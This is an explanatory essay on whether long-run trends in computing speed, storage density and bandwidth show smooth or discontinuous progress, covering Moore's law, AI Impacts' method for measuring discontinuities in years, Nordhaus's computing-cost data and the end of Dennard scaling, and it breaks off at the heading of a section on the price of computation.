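# Computing speed, data storage and bandwidth trends as evidence for smooth or discontinuous technological progress

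## The three curves and the argument built on them

For decades, computing speed, data storage and bandwidth have grown roughly exponentially, with each year's best processors, disks and cables improving on the previous year's by a similar percentage. The best known of these trends is Moore's law, which describes growth in the number of components on a chip. Similar laws describe disks and communication links.

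Forecasters also cite the three records to argue that if computing hardware has advanced along smooth curves for so long, technology in general probably advances that way too. They conclude that one can extend the curves to predict what is coming in artificial intelligence and other fields.

### Moore's two forecasts, and the 18-month version

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, in which transistors, resistors and other components share a single piece of silicon. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explained how the cost per component depends on the number of components on a chip. In simple circuits it falls almost in inverse proportion to that number, because the components share the cost of the silicon and its package. But each added component can fail, and beyond a certain size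 the yield, or share of chips that work, drops fast enough to push the cost per component up again. Moore estimated that this cost was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965. The lowest-cost number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason why it should not keep doing so for at least ten more. He expected it to reach about 1,000 components by 1970, each at a tenth of the 1965 cost, and 65,000 by 1975.

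This was a bold line to draw from five data points, which covered 1959 to 1964 according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later fitted a logistic curve to Moore's original data in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (2008). A logistic curve is the standard formula for an S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits. The fit gave a ceiling below 10,000 components, but by 2008 chips held about a billion.

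Moore's exponential forecast came true, and ten years later, by then at Intel, he examined the sources of the growth to see whether it could continue. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) estimated that complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", chiefly layouts that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He thought chips could keep growing because the defects that limited their size were not fundamental, and that line widths, then five micrometres, could shrink at least as far as one micrometre. But the densest memory designs were already close to the tightest possible packing, so he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. He therefore expected the rate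 to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His own figures support this, since growth of 640-fold over 16 years, without any contribution from cleverness, is a doubling about every 1.7 years.

In 1975 Moore predicted a rate change, a lasting change in how fast a measure improves, without any jump in its level. He had also changed the measure. In 1965 he plotted the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component, whereas in 1975 he plotted the number on complex chips, by year of introduction. Intel's *Press Kit* now states the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

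Neither of Moore's texts contains a doubling time for speed or the figure of 18 months. That figure comes from David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel, who argued that performance would double faster than the component count because clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second, were also rising. The figure is still commonly attributed to Moore, including in Magee's slides.

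### Disks and links

The counterpart for disks is named after Mark Kryder, who was chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate when a 2005 Scientific American profile, *Kryder's Law*, popularized it. The profile traced areal density, the number of bits stored per unit area of a recording surface, from 2,000 per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion, a 50-million-fold gain. A faster version, in which density doubles every 13 months, also circulates under Kryder's name. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) repeated it but immediately added that disks had not come close to that rate.

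George Gilder made the boldest claim about communication links. According to *What Next?*, computer scientist Jim Gray's 1999 list of research goals, Gilder predicted in 1995 that deployed bandwidth, the capacity installed, would triple every year.

### Three functions and six measures

A law about chips or magnetic disks stops applying when another technology replaces them. In 2006 Magee and his MIT colleague Heebyung Koh proposed tracking the function instead of the device. They divided information technology into storing, transporting and transforming information, and chose one measure of performance and one of cost for each function.

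*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reanalyses the data and presents the resulting six series. The performance measures are information stored per unit volume, kilobits per second carried by a cable, and millions of instructions per second (MIPS) executed by a machine. The cost measures are what forecasters usually call price-performance, the performance bought per inflation-adjusted dollar, here in 2004 dollars; for cables, the measure also includes distance. Because the function stays the same while the devices change, a single series can run from punch cards through magnetic tape to magnetic and optical disks, or from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century.

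Koh and Magee kept only the best performance reached up to each date. This is practical with data as patchy as theirs, because it requires tracking only the leading machines, not every machine sold. It also biases how the trend looks, because a series of records can stay flat or rise but never fall.

Koh and Magee's 2008 paper *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, which extends their method to energy, restates their earlier findings for information. Capability grew exponentially, at 19 to 37% a year, and they saw no discontinuities even where one technology displaced another on a large scale. A discontinuity is, roughly, a single advance far above the extrapolated trend, though how far above depends on the definition. They call the improvement "continual—if not continuous", which is accurate because a series of record values rises in steps.

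### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic charts

Nearly all the evidence comes on logarithmic charts. On an ordinary vertical axis equal distances stand for equal amounts; on a logarithmic one they stand for equal ratios, so the gap between 1 and 10 is as wide as the gap between 1,000 and 10,000. Suppose a quantity starts at *y*₀ and grows by a fraction *g* every year. After *t* years it has reached *y*₀(1 + *g*)^*t*, and its logarithm is

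log *y* = log *y*₀ + *t* × log(1 + *g*),

which is the equation of a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore means exponential growth, a steeper line means faster growth, and a line that bends upward means superexponential growth, whose doubling time shrinks as time passes. When Koh and Magee estimated their rates they fitted just such a straight line to the logarithms of each series.

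The doubling time is ln 2 divided by ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the annual growth rate. For growth of 41% a year that gives 0.693 / 0.344, or almost exactly two years, which is easy to check because 1.41 × 1.41 is 1.99. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn of IBM use 41% a year and a two-year doubling as the storage equivalent of Moore's law, and add the matching rate for prices. If the cost of a given area of storage medium stays constant while density rises by 41% a year, the cost of a bit falls by 0.41 / 1.41, or 29% a year, and so halves every two years.

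The same formula puts the claims so far on one footing.

| Claim | Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, forecast of 1965 | 100% | 12 months | 1,024 |
| Components per chip, forecast of 1975 | 41% | 24 months | 32 |
| Processor speed, popular version | 59% | 18 months | about 100 |
| Disk density, popular version | 90% | 13 months | about 600 |
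| Deployed bandwidth, Gilder's prediction | 200% | 8 months | about 59,000 |
| Koh and Magee's slowest rate for information technology | 19% | 4 years | about 6 |
| Koh and Magee's fastest rate for information technology | 37% | 2.2 years | about 23 |

Doubling times that sound similar lead to very different results within a decade. Someone who in 1975 had projected Moore's original rate of one doubling a year ten years ahead would have overshot by a factor of 32, since the true rate was one doubling every two years. The popular versions of the three curves also all give faster growth than any Koh and Magee measured, partly because Koh and Magee's averages include the slower decades before electronics.

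The 13-month doubling time given for Kryder's law matches none of the three rates that the same arithmetic produces. A 50-million-fold gain between 1956 and 2005 is 25.6 doublings in 49 years, or one every 23 months, which is very near Moore's revised rate. Scientific American reports a thousandfold gain over the last 15 years or so of that period, which is a doubling every 18 months. It also reports a 40-fold gain in four years, a doubling about every nine months, but the end point of that gain was a demonstration target that Kryder's research centre at Carnegie Mellon University had set itself.

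Logarithmic charts can make jumps hard to see. On an axis that covers twelve powers of ten, a sudden doubling takes up about a fortieth of the height, and a sudden tenfold increase takes up a twelfth. Yet at a doubling every two years, a tenfold increase equals more than six years of ordinary progress. A line can therefore look smooth and still contain advances that people at the time would have found startling.

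### Kurzweil's generalisation

Moore forecast one measure of one product ten years ahead. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil generalized the claim, writing in his book *The Singularity Is Near* that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber quote this line in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* and point out that Kurzweil cannot have meant it literally, because he has discussed exceptions himself, including processor clock speed, whose exponential growth broke down in 2004. His usual, narrower claim is about price-performance. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), he put the doubling time for information technologies at roughly a year.

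In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He expected a straight line on the logarithmic chart but found one that curved upward. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Gray's *What Next?* also shows acceleration over the same century, but with a doubling every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with discrete electronics, and every year since 1985. For the early decades, the two doubling times differ by more than a factor of two, which gives some idea of how much the estimates depend on which machines are chosen and how their performance is measured. Nagy and colleagues later tested all six of Koh and Magee's series and rejected a constant growth rate for every one.

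Kurzweil explains the long curve as a series of S-curves. Each approach to computing improves until it exhausts its potential, and by then engineers have the next one working in some niche. Transistors, which were already selling in portable radios, replaced vacuum tubes when nobody could shrink the tubes further and still hold a vacuum. Kurzweil counts integrated circuits as the fifth approach and expected a sixth to take over when transistors stopped shrinking, no later than 2019. Kurzweil (2006) was confident enough in this pattern to offer forecasts of the cost of a MIPS in 2010 or of sequencing a base pair of DNA in 2012, and described "very smooth exponential trends that go way beyond Moore's law".

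However, Kurzweil uses the word "exponential" loosely. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed that computing had followed exponential trends, Kurzweil replied as if Tuomi had called progress linear, and listed how much cheaper computers had become. According to Muehlhauser and Rieber, they disagreed because Tuomi used "exponential" to mean growth with a constant doubling time, while Kurzweil meant something closer to very fast growth. Forecasters can predict when computing will reach a given level only if the doubling time stays constant.

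### The argument

Put together, these materials yield an argument in three steps:

1. The performance and price-performance of computing, storage and communication have improved smoothly for decades.
2. These records are typical of technology, or at least of computing.
3. Future progress, including progress in AI, will therefore probably be smooth too, and one can forecast it by extending the trend.

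Kurzweil expects the same process to continue into machine intelligence, until by the end of the century nonbiological intelligence is "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than human intelligence. He says people living through the change would experience it as a rupture, but mathematically the growth would be continuous, at very high but finite rates.

Support for the second step comes largely from Magee and his colleagues. His 2008 slides report exponential progress in more than 40 long-run cases. Subarna Basnet and Magee, in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), cite a later survey that also found it in 73 measures across 28 fields, including electric motors and magnetic resonance imaging. Exponential progress does seem common, but the rates in the 40-odd cases ranged from about 1% a year, which doubles performance in 70 years, to 45%, which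 doubles it in less than two. Koh and Magee found energy technologies improving at only 3 to 13% a year, and attributed the gap with information technologies partly to the way information systems divide into parts that engineers can improve independently. A forecaster might therefore reasonably assume that a new technology will improve exponentially, but not that it will improve at the same rate.

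The conclusion also claims both that progress is smooth, meaning it has no jumps, and that it can be extrapolated, meaning its rate stays constant or changes predictably. The first claim can be true without the second. After 1975, the number of components per chip kept rising without a jump, but Moore's earlier trend line no longer predicted it.

The argument can fail in two ways. First, the curves may be less smooth than they look, because whoever drew them chose a flattering measure, had too few data points to catch a jump, or switched measures when growth in the first began to slow. The name "Moore's law" has been applied to component counts, then speed, then computations per dollar, which gives some reason for suspicion. Second, the curves may be accurate but not support the forecast, because a physical limit lies ahead, because computing is a special case, or because the thing forecast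 is not the thing measured. For example, a steady rise in instructions per dollar may carry a machine past the minimum level needed for some other purpose. Progress on that purpose would then look abrupt even though the hardware curve had no break.

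## What counts as a discontinuity, and how it is measured

Every series of record values rises in steps, so calling a curve smooth requires a rule for when a step is large enough to count as a jump. The research group AI Impacts has published such a rule. It searched the history of technology for abrupt advances to judge whether AI might advance abruptly, and it measures each advance by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain.

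### Counting the surplus years

In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researcher first picks a period before the advance in which the measure followed a single trend, decides whether the growth was linear or exponential, and calculates the average rate between the period's first and last points. The researcher then works out how long progress at that rate would have taken to get from the last data point before the advance to the new level, and subtracts the time that actually passed.

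AI Impacts gives an example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. One can also begin with the forecast: the trend predicted 610 units, and the surplus of 190 is worth 95 years at 2 units a year. In general, for a linear trend,

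*D* = (*y* − *y*₀) / *r* − *t*,

where *D* is the size of the discontinuity in years, *y*₀ the last value before the advance, *y* the new value, *r* the old yearly gain and *t* the number of years between the two data points.

Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, catching up after a standstill does not count as a discontinuity. If the measure had stayed at 600 for a century and then risen to 800 in one step, the discontinuity would be zero. This makes the result sensitive to trivial records. If the measure had reached 602 in year 99, the step to 800 a year later would equal 99 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the one year that elapsed would give a 98-year discontinuity.

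AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classifies discontinuities by how many years of progress at the earlier rate they equal. A moderate discontinuity equals 10 to 100 years and a large one at least 100; "substantial" covers both. The investigation ignores smaller jumps, although AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) also uses "discontinuity" for an advance in computer chess equal to a bit over five years of progress.

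A discontinuity of any size is robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departed from an established trend. *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace's (2020) summary of the project, explains that a departure from the best guess is less surprising when the earlier data are noisy, short or sparse, so the jump must be larger to stand out. A 15-year discontinuity can therefore be robust while a 300-year one is not.

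Choosing the trend also requires judgement. AI Impacts assumes linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly follow something else, and leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases. The researchers keep the old rate after one surprising advance, but after two in a row they accept that growth has become faster and start a new trend at the third point.

### Exponential trends

Suppose a measure doubles every *T* years. If its last value was *y*₀, the trend predicts *y*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. Call the ratio of the actual new value *y* to this prediction *J*, the jump above trend. At the old rate, getting from *y*₀ to *y* takes *T* × log₂(*y*/*y*₀) years, and subtracting the elapsed time gives

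*D* = *T* × log₂(*y*/*y*₀) − *t* = *T* × log₂ *J*.

The size of a discontinuity in years is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings by which the advance beat the forecast. If a measure doubles every *T* years, an advance must therefore exceed the forecast by a factor of *J* = 2^(*D*/*T*) to count as a discontinuity of *D* years. The required factor is much larger for measures that were already growing quickly.

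| Doubling time | Jump needed for 10 years | Jump needed for 100 years | Years gained by a 32-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024-fold | about 10^30 | 5 |
| 2 years | 32-fold | about 10^15 | 10 |
| 10 years | 2-fold | 1,024-fold | 50 |
| 50 years | 1.15-fold | 4-fold | 250 |

At Moore's revised rate of one doubling every two years, a new chip would have to be 32 times better than forecast to count as a moderate discontinuity. A large discontinuity would take 50 doublings at once, about twice as many as disk density went through between 1956 and 2005, and no plausible product could achieve that. If a measure doubles every 50 years, a product only 15% better than forecast is a moderate discontinuity, and the same 32-fold improvement over the forecast counts as 250 years of progress.

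This measure therefore makes fast trends look smooth almost regardless of how the progress happened. We learn almost nothing about processors from the fact that they never made a 100-year jump. The absence of 10-year jumps is more informative because it rules out single advances of 32-fold or more above trend, but an eightfold jump, equal to six years of progress, would still go uncounted.

### Years, multiples and scatter

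Surplus years suit someone who has planned around a date, because they measure the error in that date. For someone who cares about what a machine can do, the multiple *J* is more useful, because a processor eight times faster than expected makes new uses possible, however soon the trend would have reached that speed anyway. By that standard, surplus years understate jumps on fast trends.

A forecaster also cares whether the advance was surprising given how much the series usually fluctuates. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost for 53 technologies whose costs were falling. They also estimated the standard deviation of the yearly changes, which measures this fluctuation. Transistor prices fell by an average of 0.50 a year on this scale, or about 39%, with a standard deviation of 0.24.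 For hard disks the figures were 0.58 and 0.32.

Across the 53 technologies the scatter rose with the speed of improvement. Their fitted line is

*K* = 0.02 + 0.76 × *s*,

where *K* is the scatter and *s* the yearly fall in log cost. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this beforehand. They suggest that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations, or that investors in technology trade risk against return.

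Whatever its cause, the relationship partly restores the case for measuring jumps in years. Ten years of progress amount to 10*s* on the logarithmic scale. According to the fitted line, a surplus of that size in a single year is about 6 standard deviations for a technology improving at 0.02 a year and about 12 for one improving at 0.50. A 10-year jump is therefore harder to achieve on the fast trend, but only by a factor of about two. Multiples are much less comparable across technologies, since a twofold surprise would be about 20 standard deviations for the slow technology and fewer than two for the fast one. Fast technologies therefore need larger multiples to be surprising relative to their own past.

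That holds on average, but individual technologies can lie far from the line. Aluminium prices fell by 0.02 a year with a scatter of 0.08, so a 10-year surplus, a price 18% below forecast, would be 2.5 standard deviations. The same surplus in transistor prices would be about 21 standard deviations. The absence of a discontinuity in transistor prices may therefore only mean that the threshold was too high to reach, while a moderate discontinuity in aluminium prices may be little more than noise. AI Impacts allows for this problem informally with its label "robust". For computing, storage and bandwidth, it is safer to state the multiple and the past scatter as well as the years.

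### Jumps, rate changes and fast growth

People call several different patterns of progress discontinuous, and the years measure gives very different results for them. The invented series below show the main patterns, with one value every two years. The last column gives the largest surplus in each series, based on the average exponential rate from year 0 to the preceding value.

| Pattern | Year 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | Largest surplus |
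|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 0 years |
| Jump in level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 10 years |
| Rate change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2 years |
| Smooth acceleration | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 | 1.2 years |
| Slowdown | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 23 | None |
| Fast, continuous growth | 1 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1 million | 17 million | 0 years |

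Only the second row contains a discontinuity. The measure jumps to 32 times the forecast in year 8, then goes back to doubling every two years, so it stays at 32 times the forecast.

With a rate change, the doubling time falls from two years to one after year 6, and no single value arrives more than two years earlier than the preceding values would predict. But the measure gains a year on the old trend for every year at the new rate. By year 12 it is eight times what steady growth would have produced, or six years ahead, and by year 16 it would be ten years ahead. A forecast from the original trend would then be as wrong as after a moderate discontinuity, even though no discontinuity had occurred.

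In the smooth acceleration row, growth is superexponential, with a growth factor that rises from 2 to 3, then 4, and so on up to 7. No single date marks a change in the rate, although a forecaster with only a few noisy points could easily think one did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study that puts different tests of AI systems on a common scale, measured how often this kind of mistake occurs in artificial data. It fitted a line with a single bend and counted an acceleration if the slope after the bend was sufficiently steeper than before. On data with no acceleration, the method still found one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

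A change in rate also takes time to show, because confirming it requires several data points, whereas a jump in level can be visible in one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold for AI companies based on how fast capabilities are improving, and acknowledges that this threshold is backward-looking, because the gains it detects came before the newest model was available to speed up research.

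The slowdown never produces a surplus, since every value after year 6 arrives late. AI Impacts' classes count only advances that come early, so a technology could stall for decades without registering a discontinuity. The slowdown that Moore forecast in 1975 would also score zero.

The last row grows sixteenfold every two years, but each value is exactly on trend. The LessWrong post *continuous takeoff is a bad name* makes the same point about AI, that progress can be both continuous and very rapid if slightly less rapid progress came before it. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* distinguishes whether a curve breaks from how steep it is and how much calendar time is available. A government that needs three years to respond to a new capability but has only one will be late whether the capability arrives through a jump or through steep, predictable growth.

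### Sparse data, averages and the choice of baseline

AI Impacts' example shows how missing data can create a jump. Suppose historians discover 19 forgotten records between the 600 and the 800, showing that the measure climbed by 10 units every three months. Each step would have taken five years at the old rate but took a quarter of a year, so its surplus is 4.75 years, below the 10-year threshold. The start, the end and the total surplus of 95 years are unchanged, but the increase now counts as a rate change instead of a discontinuity.

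Conversely, a rate change in a slow, thinly documented series can register as several jumps. For example, a measure might grow by 1 unit a year until it reaches 120 and then by 20 units a year, with one record per decade. The next two records, 320 and 520, each count as a 190-year discontinuity, because AI Impacts keeps using the old rate until two surprises have occurred. With yearly data, each of the first two surprises would measure only 19 years.

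Long gaps also make a forecast less certain, and surplus years take no account of this. In the simplest version of Farmer and Lafond's model, where yearly surprises are independent and accumulate, the typical forecast error after *t* years is roughly

*K* × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*),

where *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The *t* comes from the accumulated surprises and the *t*²/*m* from error in the estimated rate. With the transistor's scatter and five past changes, a price at half the forecast would be about 2.6 typical errors away after one year but only 0.9 after five. The surplus is the same in both cases, but after the five-year gap it is unremarkable.

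Even with perfect records, whether progress shows a jump depends on the interval between measurements. Grace points out that every increase in altitude is strictly continuous, since an object passes through all the heights on its way up. For pellets shot into space in 1957, AI Impacts used the height they had reached after one day.

Averaging does the opposite and hides jumps. If a measure doubles overnight on 1 July, its yearly averages might go from 100 to 150 to 200. If the measure usually takes 50 years to double, this 50-year jump then appears as two smaller ones of about 29 and 21 years. Farmer and Lafond use yearly costs, many of which are averages of this kind, and they warn that averaging can make successive changes look related even when the underlying changes are independent.

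Averaging across products can hide much more. Suppose ten components each double in performance every two years, and one suddenly jumps to 32 times its trend level, which is 10 years of progress at the usual rate. The geometric average of all ten, the usual choice for quantities that grow by multiplication, rises only 41% above trend, or one year of progress.

The same thing may happen inside AI systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a model in which a neural network learns separate units of capability, each of which may appear abruptly. These units matter for different proportions of the data and appear at different times, so the network's overall error can still fall smoothly. A smooth total is therefore weak evidence that the parts improved smoothly. Record series avoid this averaging, but a single outlier machine can determine the whole curve.

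Whether a rise counts as a discontinuity, and how large it is, can depend most on the baseline, the curve that represents expected progress. Suppose a measure takes the values 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60 at ten-year intervals. The final rise, from 30 to 60, is a discontinuity of 50 years if the baseline is a straight line through the first and fifth values, and of about 15 years if it is an exponential through the same two points. The values also fit a hyperbola exactly, because their reciprocals fall by one sixtieth each decade, so there is no discontinuity if that curve is the baseline.

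The hyperbola fits best but predicts an infinite value ten years later. AI Impacts had the same problem with the tonnage of Royal Navy warships, which shows eleven moderate discontinuities against the usual baselines but none against a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the late 1860s. A flexible enough curve can absorb any jump if it is chosen after seeing the data. AI Impacts partly guards against this because it usually doesn't search for better-fitting curves, but it made an exception for optical fibre. Its *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) reports a 27-year discontinuity for fibre against an exponential baseline, but none above ten years against a double exponential.

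The size of a discontinuity also depends on whether the baseline is chosen with hindsight. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) distinguishes describing what happened from reconstructing what a forecaster could have predicted at the time. When aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic, it was unclear whether steamship speeds had been growing linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, which puts the first transatlantic flight about 500 years ahead of that trend. A forecaster in 1919 who thought the trend was exponential would have been wrong by far less. AI Impacts mostly chose description, so its figures can overstate how surprised a competent forecaster would have been.

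The choice of curve also matters in current AI forecasting. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models AI capability with S-shaped curves instead of an exponential, one for base models and another for the later gains from reasoning. It compares the curves by how closely they fit past data, which cannot show which curve future progress will follow. The model is based on the assumption that progress will level off unless another major breakthrough comes. If this model is the baseline, AI that kept improving at its old exponential rate would eventually count as a discontinuity.

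## Processor speed and the cost of computing

Until the early 2000s it made little difference which measure people meant by "Moore's law", because component counts, speed and computations per dollar were rising together. Since then, transistor counts have kept rising but clock speeds have barely moved. The rate at which computation gets cheaper depends on the processor, the task and the number of digits in each calculation.

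### From clerks to microprocessors

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compares the computing power of 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006, with that of a person working by hand. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power.

No single task suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus used different measures for different periods. He used addition time up to about 1944, then formulas that combine calculation time with memory and word length, and finally suites of test programs, or benchmarks. Linking these measures could let the index drift away from real performance. As a check, he and a colleague timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The timings implied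 that it was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the linked index's figure of 410 billion.

Between 1850 and 2006 the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, and nearly all of that decline came after the Second World War. Nordhaus estimated the rate for each decade. The table converts his logarithmic rates into ordinary yearly growth in computing power per dollar.

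| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6%, indistinguishable from zero | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus dates the wartime break to 1944, although the data do not rule out neighbouring years. He called it an acceleration in *The Progress of Computing* (2002) and a discontinuity in 2007. His regression cannot show which word is right because it fits straight lines joined end to end, which can capture a change in slope but not a jump in level.

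Nordhaus's medians for each period can show a jump. The median machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as the median machine of 1900–1939. At the previous rate of 2.4% a year, that gain would have taken about 190 years. His growth rates imply that the two medians lie about 24 years apart, so the jump was about 165 years ahead of the earlier trend, a large discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. The cost of computation fell much less, from $92 to $26 per million units in 2006 dollars. At the earlier rate of 1.1% a year, that fall would still have taken about 115 years, which puts it about 90 years ahead of trend.

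These surpluses are large partly because the earlier trends were so slow. Nordhaus warns that estimates for the early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. At those rates, a threefold error equals 46 years of progress in speed and 100 years in cost, so the jump in cost may be only measurement error. The jump in speed is harder to dismiss, and the obvious cause is the vacuum tube, which has no moving parts. The median cycle speed rose from less than one cycle per second to 25,000. But a gap of 24 years could also hide several smaller advances in quick succession, since machines built from electrical relays came between the mechanical calculators and the electronic computers.

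The rate of improvement in price-performance certainly changed at the wartime break, whether or not the level also jumped. Computing had been improving by a few per cent a year before the break, and it improved by more than 20% a year in every decade that followed. After a jump alone, it would have returned to the earlier rate. Computing speed probably jumped as well.

The rate of progress also varied in the decades after the war. If the trend of the decade before 1985 had continued, computing per dollar would have grown about ninefold by 1995. On Nordhaus's fitted line, it grew almost 1,700-fold, which put it 24 years ahead of the old trend without any single jump. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period before this acceleration.

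Even for recent machines, the measured rate of improvement depends on the benchmark. For the same 30 computers, sold between December 1998 and November 1999, performance per dollar rose 46% a year on one benchmark and 27% on another. Nordhaus asked the publishers why the rates differed and got no explanation.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The median computer in Nordhaus's data ran at 8 million cycles a second in the 1980s, 182 million in the 1990s and 1.8 billion, or 1.8 gigahertz, in 2000–2006. Smaller transistors switch faster, and for a long time they did so without making chips hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM.

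The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*,

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the number of times it switches each second. Suppose a new generation of chips reduces every length, and the voltage too, to 0.7 of its former value. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Capacitance falls to 0.7, *V*² falls to about half, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Multiplied together, these factors halve the power per transistor. The new chip has twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and uses the same power as the old one.

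All of this depends on lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, and engineers have to lower that threshold along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. But a switched-off transistor still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold each time the threshold drops by a tenth of a volt. For decades the leakage was too small to matter, but by the early 2000s it used a substantial share of a chip's power, and engineers could no longer lower the voltage much.

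With the voltage fixed, the same shrink no longer reduces the power each transistor uses if the clock speeds up by 40%. Twice as many transistors then produce twice as much heat from the same area. Even at an unchanged clock speed, the heat rises by 40%, so designers have to leave part of the chip, called dark silicon, switched off at any moment.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in the same year, but the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially, as Muehlhauser and Rieber note. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip.

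More cores help only with work that can be split up. If a share *s* of a program must run in sequence, *n* cores speed it up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If a tenth of a program must run sequentially, eight cores run it 4.7 times as fast as one core, and adding more cores can never make it more than ten times as fast. Doubling the transistor count therefore no longer brought a predictable gain in speed.

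Coyle and Hampton used an industry-standard set of benchmarks that scores each system separately on how fast it finishes a single task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. Growth in single-task performance slowed around 2005, while performance on many tasks at once kept improving at about its earlier rate until around 2015. In the late 1990s, the performance of Intel's desktop processors was growing by slightly more than 69% a year, according to a comparison in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

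Supercomputer builders had long relied on large numbers of processors. The fastest machine of November 2006 had 131,072 of them, and since June 1993 the top speed had grown by 87% a year. Nordhaus suspects that builders tuned these machines to the benchmark. A standard IBM supercomputer of 2002 also cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004, so top speeds were a poor guide to the price of computing.

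### The clock-speed forecast for 2016

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* charts clock speeds through 2016. For the years after 2001, he relied on the 2002 edition of the semiconductor industry's technology roadmap, the plan chip makers and their suppliers use to coordinate their work. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that actual clock speeds fell far short of the roadmap's projections. The exponential trend had ended in 2004.

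Nordhaus's figures illustrate how large such an error can become. Cycle speed grew by about 32% a year between the 1990s and 2000–2006. If growth had continued at that rate, the median would have risen from 1.8 gigahertz in 2000–2006 to more than 60 gigahertz by 2016, but processors in 2016 still ran at a few gigahertz.

This failure is a problem for extrapolating hardware trends, because the trend had been long and steady and the forecast came from the chip industry, whose engineers knew about leakage. It is the largest forecasting error in the record of processors, but it would not count as a discontinuity because processors fell short of the forecast rather than exceeding it.

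Kurzweil could fairly answer that he cares about computations per dollar, and that chip makers found another use for their transistors. That defence works for price-performance, but it doesn't help someone whose program runs on one core.

Growth in transistor counts has held up better than growth in clock speeds, but Moore had counted on chips getting larger, and Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the largest graphics chips now approach the maximum area that lithography equipment can print in one piece. In its Blackwell generation of 2024, NVIDIA therefore joined separate pieces of silicon, called dies, so that they behave like a single processor. The number of transistors per processor can now rise even if the number per square millimetre does not, so the count per processor has become a weaker guide to progress in miniaturization.

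The fall in costs associated with Moore's law has also become harder to sustain. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) estimate that a leading chip factory costs $7 billion, and that designing each new generation of chips and bringing it into production costs a similar amount. Of the 25 manufacturers that made the most advanced chips around 2000, only three were still investing enough to keep up.

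### The price of computation

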